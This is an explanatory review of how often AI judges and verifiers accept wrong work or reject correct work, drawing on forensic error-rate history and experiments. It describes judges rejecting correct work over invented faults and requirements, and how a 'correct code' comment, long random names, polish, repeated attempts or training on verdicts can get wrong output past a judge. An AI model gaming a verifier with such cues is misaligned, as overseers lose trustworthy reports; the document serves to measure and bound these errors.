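# How often AI verifiers accept wrong work that looks right, and how to measure and bound it

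## What a verifier does and the two ways it can be wrong

A verifier is a person or program that accepts or rejects a piece of work. The person or model that produced the work is the generator. A teacher marking an essay is a verifier, and so is a program that runs tests on new code. Increasingly, one language model writes an answer and a second, called an AI judge, reads it and returns a verdict. People use verifiers because they cannot check everything themselves, so work that a verifier accepts tends to go into use without another check.

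AI judges grade free-form benchmark answers that a program could not compare with a key, review code changes before a team adopts them, and supply rewards in training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the errors that verifiers make in training. The model being trained writes several responses to one problem, and a verifier scores each response 1 or 0. The training algorithm then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely, including wrong ones that the verifier mistakenly scored 1. For mathematics, the verifier is often a short program that compares the final answer with a key, and for code it is usually a set of tests. Either check is seldom possible in medicine, science and open-ended writing, so developers there turn to AI judges, often with a written list of grading criteria.

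Research may be the hardest case for a verifier because AI systems can write more code and run more experiments than any supervisor could read through. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to that volume. Outside research, the verifier is often one person checking one model's answer, which is the situation *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) starts from.

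Scalable oversight is research on making such verdicts trustworthy when the generator is more capable than its overseer. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human supervision in training, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Most proposals change how the checking is done. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes debate, in which models argue against each other before a weaker judge, and methods that break a hard question into parts a human can check. Another approach is to give the overseer more computing power, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a warning that both this and debate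 may fail for superhuman systems. There is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production. Each of these protocols can end with a person or system accepting or rejecting an output, and those decisions can be checked for errors like any other verifier's.

### Two errors and three rates

Litmus paper should turn red in acid. It can fail by staying blue in an acid, or by turning red in something else, an example that the criminologist Cole (2005), in *More than Zero*, uses to explain what an error rate is. A verifier, likewise, can reject a correct output or accept a wrong one. Suppose it checks 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong:

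| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 940 | 10 | 950 |
| Wrong output | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

Three rates come out of this table, each with its own denominator:

- The false acceptance rate is the share of all wrong outputs that the verifier accepts: 30 of 50, or 60%.
- The false rejection rate is the share of all correct outputs that the verifier rejects: 10 of 950, or about 1%.
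- The false discovery rate is the share of all accepted outputs that are wrong: 30 of 970, or about 3%.

Papers on AI and on forensics usually call a false acceptance a false positive, and a false rejection a false negative.

The false acceptance rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both count the same 30 wrong outputs that the verifier accepted. The false acceptance rate is their share of all wrong outputs, while the false discovery rate is their share of all accepted outputs. The false discovery rate depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that were wrong before any checking (5% here). If half the outputs were wrong, more than a third of those the same verifier accepted would be wrong.

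*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US president's council of science advisers (PCAST), discusses a 2002 FBI study of hair comparison that shows why the denominator matters. In 80 past cases, FBI examiners had found two hairs indistinguishable under the microscope, but DNA analysis showed that in 9 of those cases (11%) the hairs came from different people. If "indistinguishable" counts as an acceptance, that 11% is a false discovery rate. To get the false acceptance rate, one would also need to know in how many cases the examiners had correctly told apart hairs from different people.

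The number people most often quote is neither of these. It is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, and in the example it comes to 960 of 1,000, or 96%. That sounds respectable for a verifier that let through 30 of the 50 wrong outputs. A rubber stamp that accepted everything unread would score 95%. With *b* for the base rate,

accuracy = 1 − *b* × (false acceptance rate) − (1 − *b*) × (false rejection rate).

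When *b* is small, the false acceptance rate has little effect on accuracy. At a base rate of 5%, missing every error lowers a verifier's accuracy by only five percentage points.

Real verifiers err in different directions. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Programs of this kind can fail to recognise "0.5" as "1/2". A language model checking answers to the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

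The Youden index, which is 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate, combines the two rates into a single figure that doesn't depend on the base rate. It is 0 for the rubber stamp and about 0.39 for the verifier in the table, so it shows a difference between them that accuracy hides. But it treats the two errors as equally bad, and often they are not. Gupta and Joshi describe one set of training experiments on code in which false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same value of the index.

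The errors also differ in how they are discovered. Someone whose correct work is rejected has a reason to complain or try again. Nobody complains about an acceptance, so false acceptances can accumulate without leaving any trace in the verifier's records, and are found only if someone looks for them.

### What forensic examiners do

Forensic examiners have worked with this problem for more than a century. They compare a trace, such as a fingerprint or the marks on a bullet, with a reference sample to determine whether the two might share a source. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), a chapter in a manual for US federal judges, calls this task feature comparison.

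*Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* (Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues, 2014) describes how examiners compare fingerprints. The latent print, which comes from the crime scene, is often partial, smudged or distorted. The known print, which police take under controlled conditions, is larger and clearer. An examiner studies the latent print, compares it with the known one, weighs the similarities and differences, and reaches a conclusion. A second examiner checks that conclusion. No formal rule sets which features to use or how much agreement is enough, so examiners rely on training and experience.

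Here, the output under test is the claim that both prints come from the same finger. An examiner who declares an identification accepts the claim, one who declares an exclusion rejects it, and one who reports "inconclusive" does neither. The dangerous items are close non-matches, which are very similar prints from different people and correspond to wrong answers that look right. Larger databases make close non-matches more common because the search software picks candidates that resemble the latent print.

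Forensic examiners seldom learn whether they decided correctly. *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence* (Koehler, 2018) points out that real cases have no ground truth, meaning a correct answer established independently of the examiner. A conviction cannot serve as ground truth, since the jury may have convicted because of the examiner's testimony. *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (National Academy of Sciences, 2009) contrasts forensics with medicine, where a doctor can follow the patient to see whether the diagnosis was right, and where quality programmes in mammography provide timely feedback on diagnoses.

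Without such feedback, a claim of perfection is hard to refute, and fingerprint examiners claimed perfection for decades. A 1985 FBI manual described fingerprinting as infallible. In 1993 the US Supreme Court told federal judges to consider the known or potential error rate of a scientific technique. Examiners might have responded by measuring their error rate, but government lawyers instead told one court, as Cole recounts, that it "remains zero".

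Known mistakes did little to weaken the claim. Cole catalogued 22 misattributions from the public record, and the FBI had recently apologised to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whom its examiners wrongly linked to the 2004 Madrid bombing. Defenders of the method dismissed each case as a one-off. Cole replies that the unusual circumstances of these cases more likely explain why the errors were discovered than why they happened. This seems right, and it means that an error rate cannot be calculated from a list of exposed errors, because nobody knows how many errors stayed hidden or how many comparisons examiners made in total.

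Examiners' own impressions are a poor substitute for measured error rates. Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022), in *Surveying practicing firearm examiners*, questioned 79 people who compare bullets and cartridge cases. About a third gave no estimate of their field's false positive rate. The others' estimates ranged from 0.01% to 10%, with a median of 1%, and very few participants could name a study that supported their view. When asked how often a second examiner disagreed with them, 72.4% answered "rarely" and 22.4% "never". The first examiners may have been nearly always right, but disagreement would also be rare if the second examiners tended to repeat the first ones' mistakes.

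### The demand for measured error rates

Congress asked a National Academy of Sciences committee to study the state of forensic science. In its report, the committee concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had rigorous evidence that it could consistently link a trace to one specific person or source. It rejected claims of a zero error rate as "not plausible" (*'Badly Fragmented' Forensic Science System Needs Overhaul*, the report's 2009 press release). Even if every finger is unique, impressions of two fingers can be similar enough to confuse. The committee called for researchers to measure accuracy on realistic casework, across a representative sample of examiners and laboratories, and to separate a field's average performance from that of the individual examiner.

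Seven years later, PCAST specified what would count as evidence. A method that depends on human judgment can't be validated step by step, because the steps are in the examiner's head. PCAST therefore asked for black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many items with known answers and researchers count the errors. It held that experience, certification, professional consensus and personal confidence could not replace such a count. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as a valid method, but found that its false positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on an FBI study, or 1 in 18 based on a study by another crime laboratory. In a survey cited by Koehler, the public's median estimates of the chance of an examiner's error were far lower, ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million across five forensic fields.

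Prosecutors, the FBI and several associations of forensic laboratories and examiners attacked the PCAST report. Some argued that PCAST had ignored existing research, others that the daily experience of examiners should carry weight. PCAST invited the critics to send the missing studies. According to Koehler, none arrived, and the FBI eventually conceded that there were none. The Department of Justice disputed, among other things, that a method can be validated only by strictly following one fixed set of design criteria. That is arguable, since researchers can design a sound test in more than one way, but someone still has to measure the error rate. The advisory committee for the federal rules of evidence has since moved towards PCAST's position. In its 2023 note, which the National Academies guide reproduces, the committee urges judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate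 where possible, and tells experts who rely on subjective methods to avoid claims of 100% certainty.

Anyone who relies on an AI judge can ask for the same kind of evidence as for fingerprint examiners. But unlike fingerprints, the outputs an AI verifier checks can come from generators that developers trained on verifiers' verdicts. This training could make wrong outputs as polished as right ones, with the same fluency, formatting, length, confidence and citations, all of which can change while correctness stays the same. We therefore need to know how often a verifier accepts wrong work, whether polish raises that rate, and what upper limit on it anyone can defend.

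## Whether polish makes AI judges accept wrong answers

Whether an AI judge accepts too many wrong answers and whether polish makes it accept more are separate questions, though critics often claim both. A judge that accepts every answer already accepts all the wrong ones, so polish has no effect. A strict judge might accept 2% of wrong answers in plain form and 10% of the same answers once someone has polished them. It still accepts few wrong answers, but polish makes it five times as likely to accept one.

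A lenient judge has a high false acceptance rate, however the work is presented. The effect of polish is the difference between a judge's false acceptance rates on polished and plain versions of the same wrong outputs. A lenient judge needs to require stronger evidence, while a judge swayed by polish might improve if someone removed the polish first.

### How lenient AI judges are

The clearest measurement of leniency on open-ended work comes from feedback on students' programs. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had each of 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts labelled all the comments from six of the models and found about 450 of some 6,000 (7.5%) invalid, because they suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. The same 14 models then judged the comments: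 five OpenAI models (versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), three Claude models (Opus 3, Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5), four Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 models, Qwen Coder Plus and DeepSeek V2.5.

Most of these judges recognised over 96% of the valid comments but caught under 25% of the invalid ones, a false acceptance rate above 75%. A judge at exactly 96% and 25% would still be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that accepted every comment (92.5%). The exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge. Jain and colleagues present this as a trade of one error for another, but the trade improved the Youden index, which is 0.37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 0.2 for a judge at 96% and 25%.

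The judges did not always lean towards acceptance. Experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The judge furthest from the experts' figure accepted too few comments, though about a tenth of all verdicts lacked a usable label, which may have contributed to the low estimate.

Verifiers also err towards acceptance in mathematics, but less strongly, as with the language model that accepted a third of wrong answers to competition problems. The survey by Gupta and Joshi also reports that when verifiers disagreed about a response, it was usually wrong, which suggests that the verifiers who accepted it were more often at fault. Judges that work from written grading criteria err less often but still lean towards acceptance. One weak judge credited 10.3% of unmet criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, and withheld credit for 6.8%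 of met criteria in medicine and 4.4% in science. A panel of stronger models determined which criteria were met, so these rates exclude any mistake that the judge shared with the panel.

False acceptance rates range from 10% to over 75%, so knowing that AI judges tend to be lenient isn't enough to predict the rate on a new task. The figures also don't show that polish causes the false acceptances. The invalid comments on student programs were presumably as fluent as the valid ones, since the same models wrote both, but nobody gave the judges clumsy versions for comparison. Gupta and Joshi also report that some judges approve empty or meaningless text, so judges can accept wrong output even when it isn't polished.

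### Changing the presentation and nothing else

Comparing a judge's verdicts on naturally occurring polished and plain answers would not show whether polish itself makes the judge more likely to accept an answer. Polished answers may come from better models, which are right more often and whose mistakes may be harder to see. Either difference could raise acceptance even if polish had no effect.

To test whether polish makes a judge accept wrong answers, researchers can take a wrong output, make a second version that differs only in presentation, and give both to the same judge. If the judge accepts the polished versions more often over many pairs, the presentation caused the difference, apart from random variation in the judge's verdicts. This conclusion holds only if the polishing didn't change whether the output was correct. Researchers also need to report results for wrong and correct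 outputs separately. If polish makes a judge accept more of both, its accuracy rises on correct outputs and falls on wrong ones, so its average accuracy may barely change.

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) met both conditions. The researchers collected programs submitted by people to a beginners' programming contest, in five languages. For each language, they used 200 correct programs and 200 that ran but gave wrong answers. They removed all existing comments, then made altered copies that behaved exactly like the originals. Some copies had a comment at the top stating that the code was correct, that an expert wrote it, or that a beginner did. In others, random 24-letter strings replaced the variable names. The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Claude-3.5-Sonnet, two Llama-3.1 models and two CodeLlama models. Each judge saw the task and the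 code, but no tests or model solution, and reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. The table gives the false acceptance rates of four of the judges on Python.

| Judge | Unaltered | "Correct code" | Expert author | Beginner author | Random long names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 39.2% | 29.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 39.8% | 32.2% | 48.2% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 18.7% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
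| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 16.5% | 15.1% | 18.1% |

The two-word comment "correct code" raised the false acceptance rate by 12 to 25 percentage points. It also raised the rate for these four judges in C++, Java and JavaScript, by at least 7 points each time. The claim of expert authorship had no consistent effect. Depending on the judge and language, its effect ranged from a 4.5-point decrease to a 4.3-point increase, and with 200 wrong programs per language, changes of that size could be chance.

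Results on wrong outputs should be reported separately, because a judge's overall accuracy can rise even as it accepts more wrong work. Without the comment, Llama-3.1-70B was too strict, accepting only 49.0% of correct Python programs. With it, the judge accepted 83.3%. Since half the programs were correct, its accuracy rose from 66% to 71%, even though its false acceptance rate more than doubled.

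The features that sway an AI judge need not be ones that a human reader would find impressive. All four judges accepted more wrong Python programs when the programs contained variable names of 24 random letters, which make code harder for a person to read. In a follow-up with Gemini-2.0-Flash, the effect began with names of two letters and grew with length. Adding unused functions had a similar effect. One made no consistent difference across judges, but eight raised Gemini's false acceptance rate from 36.5% to 53.4%. Moon and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of these cues from that of the extra length they added.

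When Gemini-2.0-Flash had to write test cases before its verdict, the "correct code" comment raised its false acceptance rate by 6.7 points instead of 11.7. However, the judge also became stricter with unaltered programs, and its acceptance of correct ones fell from 79.7% to 63.8%.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked AI judges to pick the better answer from each of 5,352 pairs of answers to coding tasks. Each pair had one right answer and one wrong one. They changed only how a short note in the prompt described the code, for instance by calling the first answer a refined revision and the second an unrefined draft. The judges were Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and a proprietary GPT model.

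When the wrong answer came first, Qwen3-4B chose it in 24.6% of the code-writing pairs if there was no note. The share rose to 34.5% when a note called the wrong answer refined and to 33.2% when the note described its tone as confident. It fell to about 20% when the note described the answer as long and highly detailed, or as having rich formatting and engaging trivia. The formatting note also made the GPT model less likely to choose the answer it described. In test-writing tasks, the model's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when that note described the correct answer.

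The notes had the most effect where the judge was least accurate. On easy code-repair pairs, the "refined" note raised Qwen3-4B's share of wrong choices from 3.8% to 6.0%; on hard pairs, it raised the share from 45.5% to 63.3%. If this holds more widely, tests on easy errors will underestimate the effect of polish on the errors that most need catching.

These results do not translate directly into false acceptance rates, because the judge had to choose one of two answers and could not reject both. The notes also only made claims about presentation. They did not make the code itself longer or better formatted. A judge may be less likely to choose an answer labelled long-winded and still be swayed by actual length, as Gemini was by unused functions. Qwen3-4B returned a verdict in the required form for only about 44% of inputs, and the published accuracies appear to leave out the rest, so adding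 a note may also have changed which pairs were counted.

Research proposals are less clearly right or wrong. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the style, adding length, grand claims, confidence or talk of novelty. Others changed the substance, such as by adding a logical flaw. Two people checked a sample of 320 pairs and found that 93.1% preserved the scientific content, so some of the measured "style" effect could still come from changed content. Six judges scored the variants: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two models specialised in reviewing papers.

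Compared with a mere paraphrase, a change of style moved the four general-purpose judges' scores by 0.57 points on average. This average ignores whether the score rose or fell. The largest shifts were in scores for clarity, where style arguably should count. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, restyling changed 4.6% of the top 5 and 15.9% of the top 30. Such changes could decide which ideas get funding or computing time.

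The paper's title claims more than its results support. When a strong idea in plain words competed with a weak one in persuasive packaging, the judges scored the strong idea higher only 55.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that style misled them, because in the test of substance itself they scored the better idea higher only 50.4% of the time. The two tests used different pairs, and both counted ties as failures, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that these judges had trouble recognising substance even without persuasive packaging to distract them. Results also varied widely between judges. Without background literature, Qwen3.5-4B favoured the strong but plain idea in 94% of pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 in 75% and Llama-3.1-8B in 1%. OpenReviewer, one of the reviewing models, hardly reacted to style when it had a fixed set of papers for context, but only because it scored nearly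 everything the same.

Of the three experiments, only the one by Moon and colleagues measures how presentation changes the false acceptance rate. It provides evidence that explicit assertions of correctness cause judges to accept more wrong code, and less clear evidence that length does too. Its judges date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the three experiments included a model as recent as GPT-6-astra. Stronger models may resist these cues better, but in this study false descriptions of the task misled GPT-4o more easily than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

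### Judges and checkers that reject too much

Some AI verifiers reject correct work more often than they accept wrong work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) asked five models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Claude-4.5-Sonnet, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B) whether programs met their task descriptions. They used more than 700 tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. On HumanEval, a set of short Python functions, GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the buggy programs but rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. On MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks, Claude-4.5-Sonnet accepted 6.6% of the buggy programs and rejected 58.5% of the correct ones.

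Asking GPT-4o to take more care by also explaining its verdict and proposing a fix made it a worse judge. It accepted no buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 73.2% of the correct ones. The effect was smaller for the other models, and Mistral-Small accepted more buggy HumanEval programs when it had to explain its verdict. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongful rejections. In nearly half, the judge reported a logic error that did not exist, and in another 14.1% it said the code broke a requirement that the task never stated.

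GPT-4o was thus a strict judge of Python here but a lenient one in the contest experiment, where it accepted 36.9% of wrong programs and rejected 15.3% of correct ones. Gemini-2.0-Flash was also more lenient in the contest experiment, accepting 36.5% of the wrong programs there but only 8.5% of the buggy HumanEval programs. The prompts differed, but the difference in the wrong programs probably mattered more. Jin and Chen's benchmarks consist largely of short functions with planted bugs. The contest programs were real attempts by people who presumably thought they had solved the problem, so they are closer to wrong answers that look right. If so, GPT-4o's strictness depends on the kind of errors it is judging, and a false acceptance rate measured on planted errors may be far too low for natural ones.

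A model can also write a program that does the checking. In *VerifierBench* (2026), Yin, Chen and colleagues asked 19 models to write such checkers for 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or repairing software. Each model saw the instructions and could try things out in the task's environment, but did not get a reference solution. The researchers ran the checkers on 4,993 solutions known to be valid or invalid, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat. Every model's checkers were more accurate on invalid solutions than on valid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. The best overall, from GPT-6-astra, accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones.

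Most of this strictness came from checkers that rejected every solution. In the records Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, these checkers produced 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections. One banking checker rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless query missing from its list of permitted actions. The model's own trial solution had not included the query, so testing the checker on it could not have revealed the mistake. Checkers that reject everything also reject every invalid solution, so the high rejection rates overstate how well the checkers distinguish valid solutions from invalid ones.

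The judge in *D3-Gym* (2026), by Moussa, Li and colleagues, also erred on the strict side. GPT-5.2 and one of the researchers each judged the output files of 52 scientific data analyses. They agreed on 48, and in the other four cases the model rejected output that the human accepted. The published rates imply that the human rejected 21 outputs, so the model accepted none of the 21 that the human considered wrong. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a judge that accepts one wrong output in ten would still have about a one-in-nine chance of rejecting all 21. The judge also only had to check that the requested files existed, held real content and looked plausible, so an analysis with a subtle error could pass without counting as a mistake.

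### What decides the direction of error

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it, more than on whether it is a model or a program. The results above fit that conclusion:

| Verifier | Wrong work it faced | Wrong work accepted | Correct work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 14 models (Jain and colleagues) | Invalid feedback on student code | Over 75% | Under 4% |
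| GPT-4o (Moon and colleagues) | Failed contest programs in Python | 36.9% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o (Jin and Chen) | Buggy HumanEval functions | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| Checkers by GPT-6-astra (Yin and colleagues) | Errors and cheating in agent tasks | At most 5.4% | At most 32.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (Moussa and colleagues) | Missing or implausible output files | 0 of 21 | 4 of 31 |

A plausible explanation is that verifiers differ in what they do when they cannot tell whether an answer is right. A judge that looks for faults accepts an answer if it finds none, so it wrongly accepts an answer whose faults it cannot detect. A program that checks for a particular result rejects anything else, including valid answers that its author did not foresee. If this explanation is right, asking a judge to explain and fix faults makes it more likely to reject an answer because it will report faults whether or not they exist.

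Reference answers can help an AI verifier tell correct work from wrong work. In a second experiment, Moussa and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write scripts that checked solutions to 50 scientific tasks, and compared their verdicts with those of scripts written by doctoral students. With access to reference outputs, the model's scripts accepted 66.1% of the correct solutions and 9.0% of the wrong ones. Without them, the scripts accepted none of the correct solutions and about 1% of the wrong ones. Reference outputs were not enough on their own. When Claude had them but did not make a plan first, its scripts accepted only 3.4% of the correct solutions.

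Giving a reference answer to a judge that reads solutions makes its task closer to comparison. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small models from the Llama, Qwen and Phi families the correct answer along with a solution to check. The largest had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The best, Phi-4, was right in 89.6% of 64,824 verdicts, though that figure does not measure how many wrong solutions it accepted. A judge with a reference answer can still be lenient. Gupta and Joshi define model-based verifiers as models that compare a response with a reference, and they place the lenient judge of competition maths in that category.

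The errors a program makes when checking work depend on what it checks. Programs that compare final answers with a key tend to err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Tests for code tend to err by accepting wrong programs, because a program can pass if no test covers its mistake. On MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that a longer set of tests rejected, although on inspection only about half of such cases were real errors.

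That pattern can reverse when language models write the tests. In one set of software-repair tasks in the survey, 61.9% of the model-written tests were defective and rejected the known correct repair. Language models in VerifierBench often turned features of one expected solution into requirements for all solutions, which may explain the defects. People can make this mistake too, but benchmark developers usually have a correct solution to try their tests on.

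Instructions can also change a judge's accuracy, especially if the judge is a weaker model. When Laddha and colleagues told judges to be lenient by giving partial credit and forgiving errors, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because it began to accept wrong answers that showed a reasonable attempt. When Phi-4-mini reasoned at length, an instruction to be strict lowered its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%, apparently because it began to doubt correct answers. When Qwen3-14B gave short verdicts, its accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points across six such instructions. A published error rate therefore applies to the combination of model and prompt that was tested.

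Replacing an AI judge with a program removes the effect of a confident tone, but the program can still reject correct answers because of how they are written. Gupta and Joshi describe four set-ups of standard maths checkers that accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently. In one set-up, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on answers that the checker should have handled.

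## Why errors get harder to catch as generators improve

A verifier's false acceptance rate applies only to the generator whose work it checked. If the generator changes, the same verifier may accept more wrong answers. A more capable generator may make subtler mistakes. A generator with many attempts may eventually produce a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and one trained on the verifier's verdicts may learn which wrong answers it accepts. Forensic science offers a close parallel for repeated attempts, but a poor one for training.

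### Subtler mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied capability using GPT-4o and 14 open language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 15 models served as both a generator and a verifier. Every model answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, drawn from 12 benchmarks, 64 times each. Each verifier then judged eight of each generator's answers to each problem, half of them wrong where possible. It saw no answer key and had to reason in writing before giving its verdict.

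Nearly every verifier accepted a larger share of wrong answers from strong generators than from weak ones. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 32% of the wrong maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi quote this result without its conditions. The figures are for one verifier in one subject, and they cover only problems that every generator answered wrongly at least once. That restriction makes the comparison fairer, because it excludes easy problems that the weak generator sometimes gets wrong and the strong one never does. But it also means that neither figure is Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate for mathematics as a whole. The trend held in all three subjects, and also when the researchers added reasoning models and a model with 235 billion parameters.

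Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of mistakes generators make. A strong generator that misses a case early on tends to reason consistently afterward, so its solution reads like a correct one. Weak generators more often contradict themselves, which a verifier can detect even if it can't solve the problem. Another language model searched the solutions for such surface errors and found fewer in those from stronger generators. This differs from the effect of polish in the presentation experiments because the mistakes themselves differ.

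Two other factors may have contributed to the 83%. The verifier and the strong generator are both Qwen models and may be prone to the same errors, whereas the weak generator is a Llama model. Also, if a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a strong generator's correct answer is marked wrong, and a verifier that rightly accepts it looks too lenient. Shared model family can't explain a trend that appears with nearly all verifiers, but wrong answer keys could exaggerate the trend for every verifier.

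Using a stronger verifier does not always help much. On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers. On hard maths problems, their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected) levelled off at around 65%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B also shrank as the generators got stronger.

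Users can encounter fewer errors even as the false acceptance rate rises. Suppose half of a weak generator's answers are wrong, compared with a tenth of a strong generator's. The verifier has the two false acceptance rates above and accepts 90% of correct answers from either generator. Then about 26% of the answers it accepts from the weak generator are wrong, compared with about 9% of those from the strong one. Users of the strong generator see fewer errors mainly because it makes fewer. The verifier reduces its share of wrong answers only from 10% to about 9%.

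The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict with *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). They found that, among programs that passed the standard tests of two coding benchmarks, those by weaker models more often failed a longer set of tests. They call this a higher false positive rate, but it is a higher false discovery rate, the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Weaker models write more wrong programs, so this share can be higher for them even if the tests catch a larger fraction of their errors.

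### Repeated attempts

A generator that fails once can try again. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, and a generator makes 20 attempts at a problem it cannot solve. The verifier rejects all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is about 64%. The false acceptance rate is still 5%, but the user sees only answers that passed, and on this problem all of those are wrong.

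This calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent 5% chance of fooling the verifier. If the verifier instead accepts every wrong answer on 5% of problems and none on the others, the chance stays at 5% however many attempts are made. Real verifiers presumably fall between these two cases. Stroebl and colleagues, for instance, traced much of the difference between weak and strong models to a subset of tasks with poor tests.

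Repeated attempts also help less than expected on problems that the generator can sometimes solve. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *a* the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* its false acceptance rate. Each attempt ends in an accepted correct answer with probability *pa*, in an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, and otherwise in a rejection. If the generator keeps trying until something passes, then

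chance that the accepted answer is correct = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula, so extra attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but not that a passing answer is correct. With *f* at 5% and a verifier that accepts all correct answers, the accepted answer is correct 95% of the time if half of the attempts are correct, 69% if one in ten is, and 17% if one in a hundred is. When problems vary in difficulty, extra attempts can make accepted answers less reliable, because the generator soon gets an answer accepted on easy problems and later acceptances come increasingly from problems it rarely solves.

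Stroebl and colleagues estimated how many attempts are worthwhile. They sampled 200 programs per task from each model, gave one point for returning a correct program, and deducted up to eight points for returning a wrong one that had passed the tests. With a penalty for wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. For weak models it could be zero, meaning it was better not to use the model at all. These limits disappear if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that checks formal proofs.

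Fingerprint database searches involve the same kind of repetition, since the software picks candidates from a very large number of known prints. If the person who left the print isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, and the examiner sees the ones that most resemble the print.

Koehler and Shiquan Liu measured how often such close non-matches mislead examiners. According to the abstract in Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non matches* (2020), 125 fingerprint agencies took a mandatory proficiency test that included two of them. The false positive rates were 15.9% (17 of 107) on one pair and 28.1% (27 of 96) on the other. Allowing for chance, the true rates could plausibly be about 10% to 24% and 19% to 38%. By contrast, the FBI's black-box study, cited in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, found a false positive rate of 0.1%.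 Two pairs of prints cannot represent all close non-matches, but the gap is large enough to show that an average rate is a poor estimate of the rate on the hardest cases.

Some comparisons contain repeated attempts that nobody counts. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) describes an examiner checking whether a certain tool cut a wire. The examiner makes a test cut with the tool, then slides the wire's cut surface along the test cut, looking for a place where the fine lines match. A 2 mm wire has 7.5 non-overlapping positions along a 15 mm blade, and the blade has two sides, so the search involves at least 15 comparisons. An algorithm that shifts the image pixel by pixel makes about 40,000, though these overlap heavily and are far from independent.

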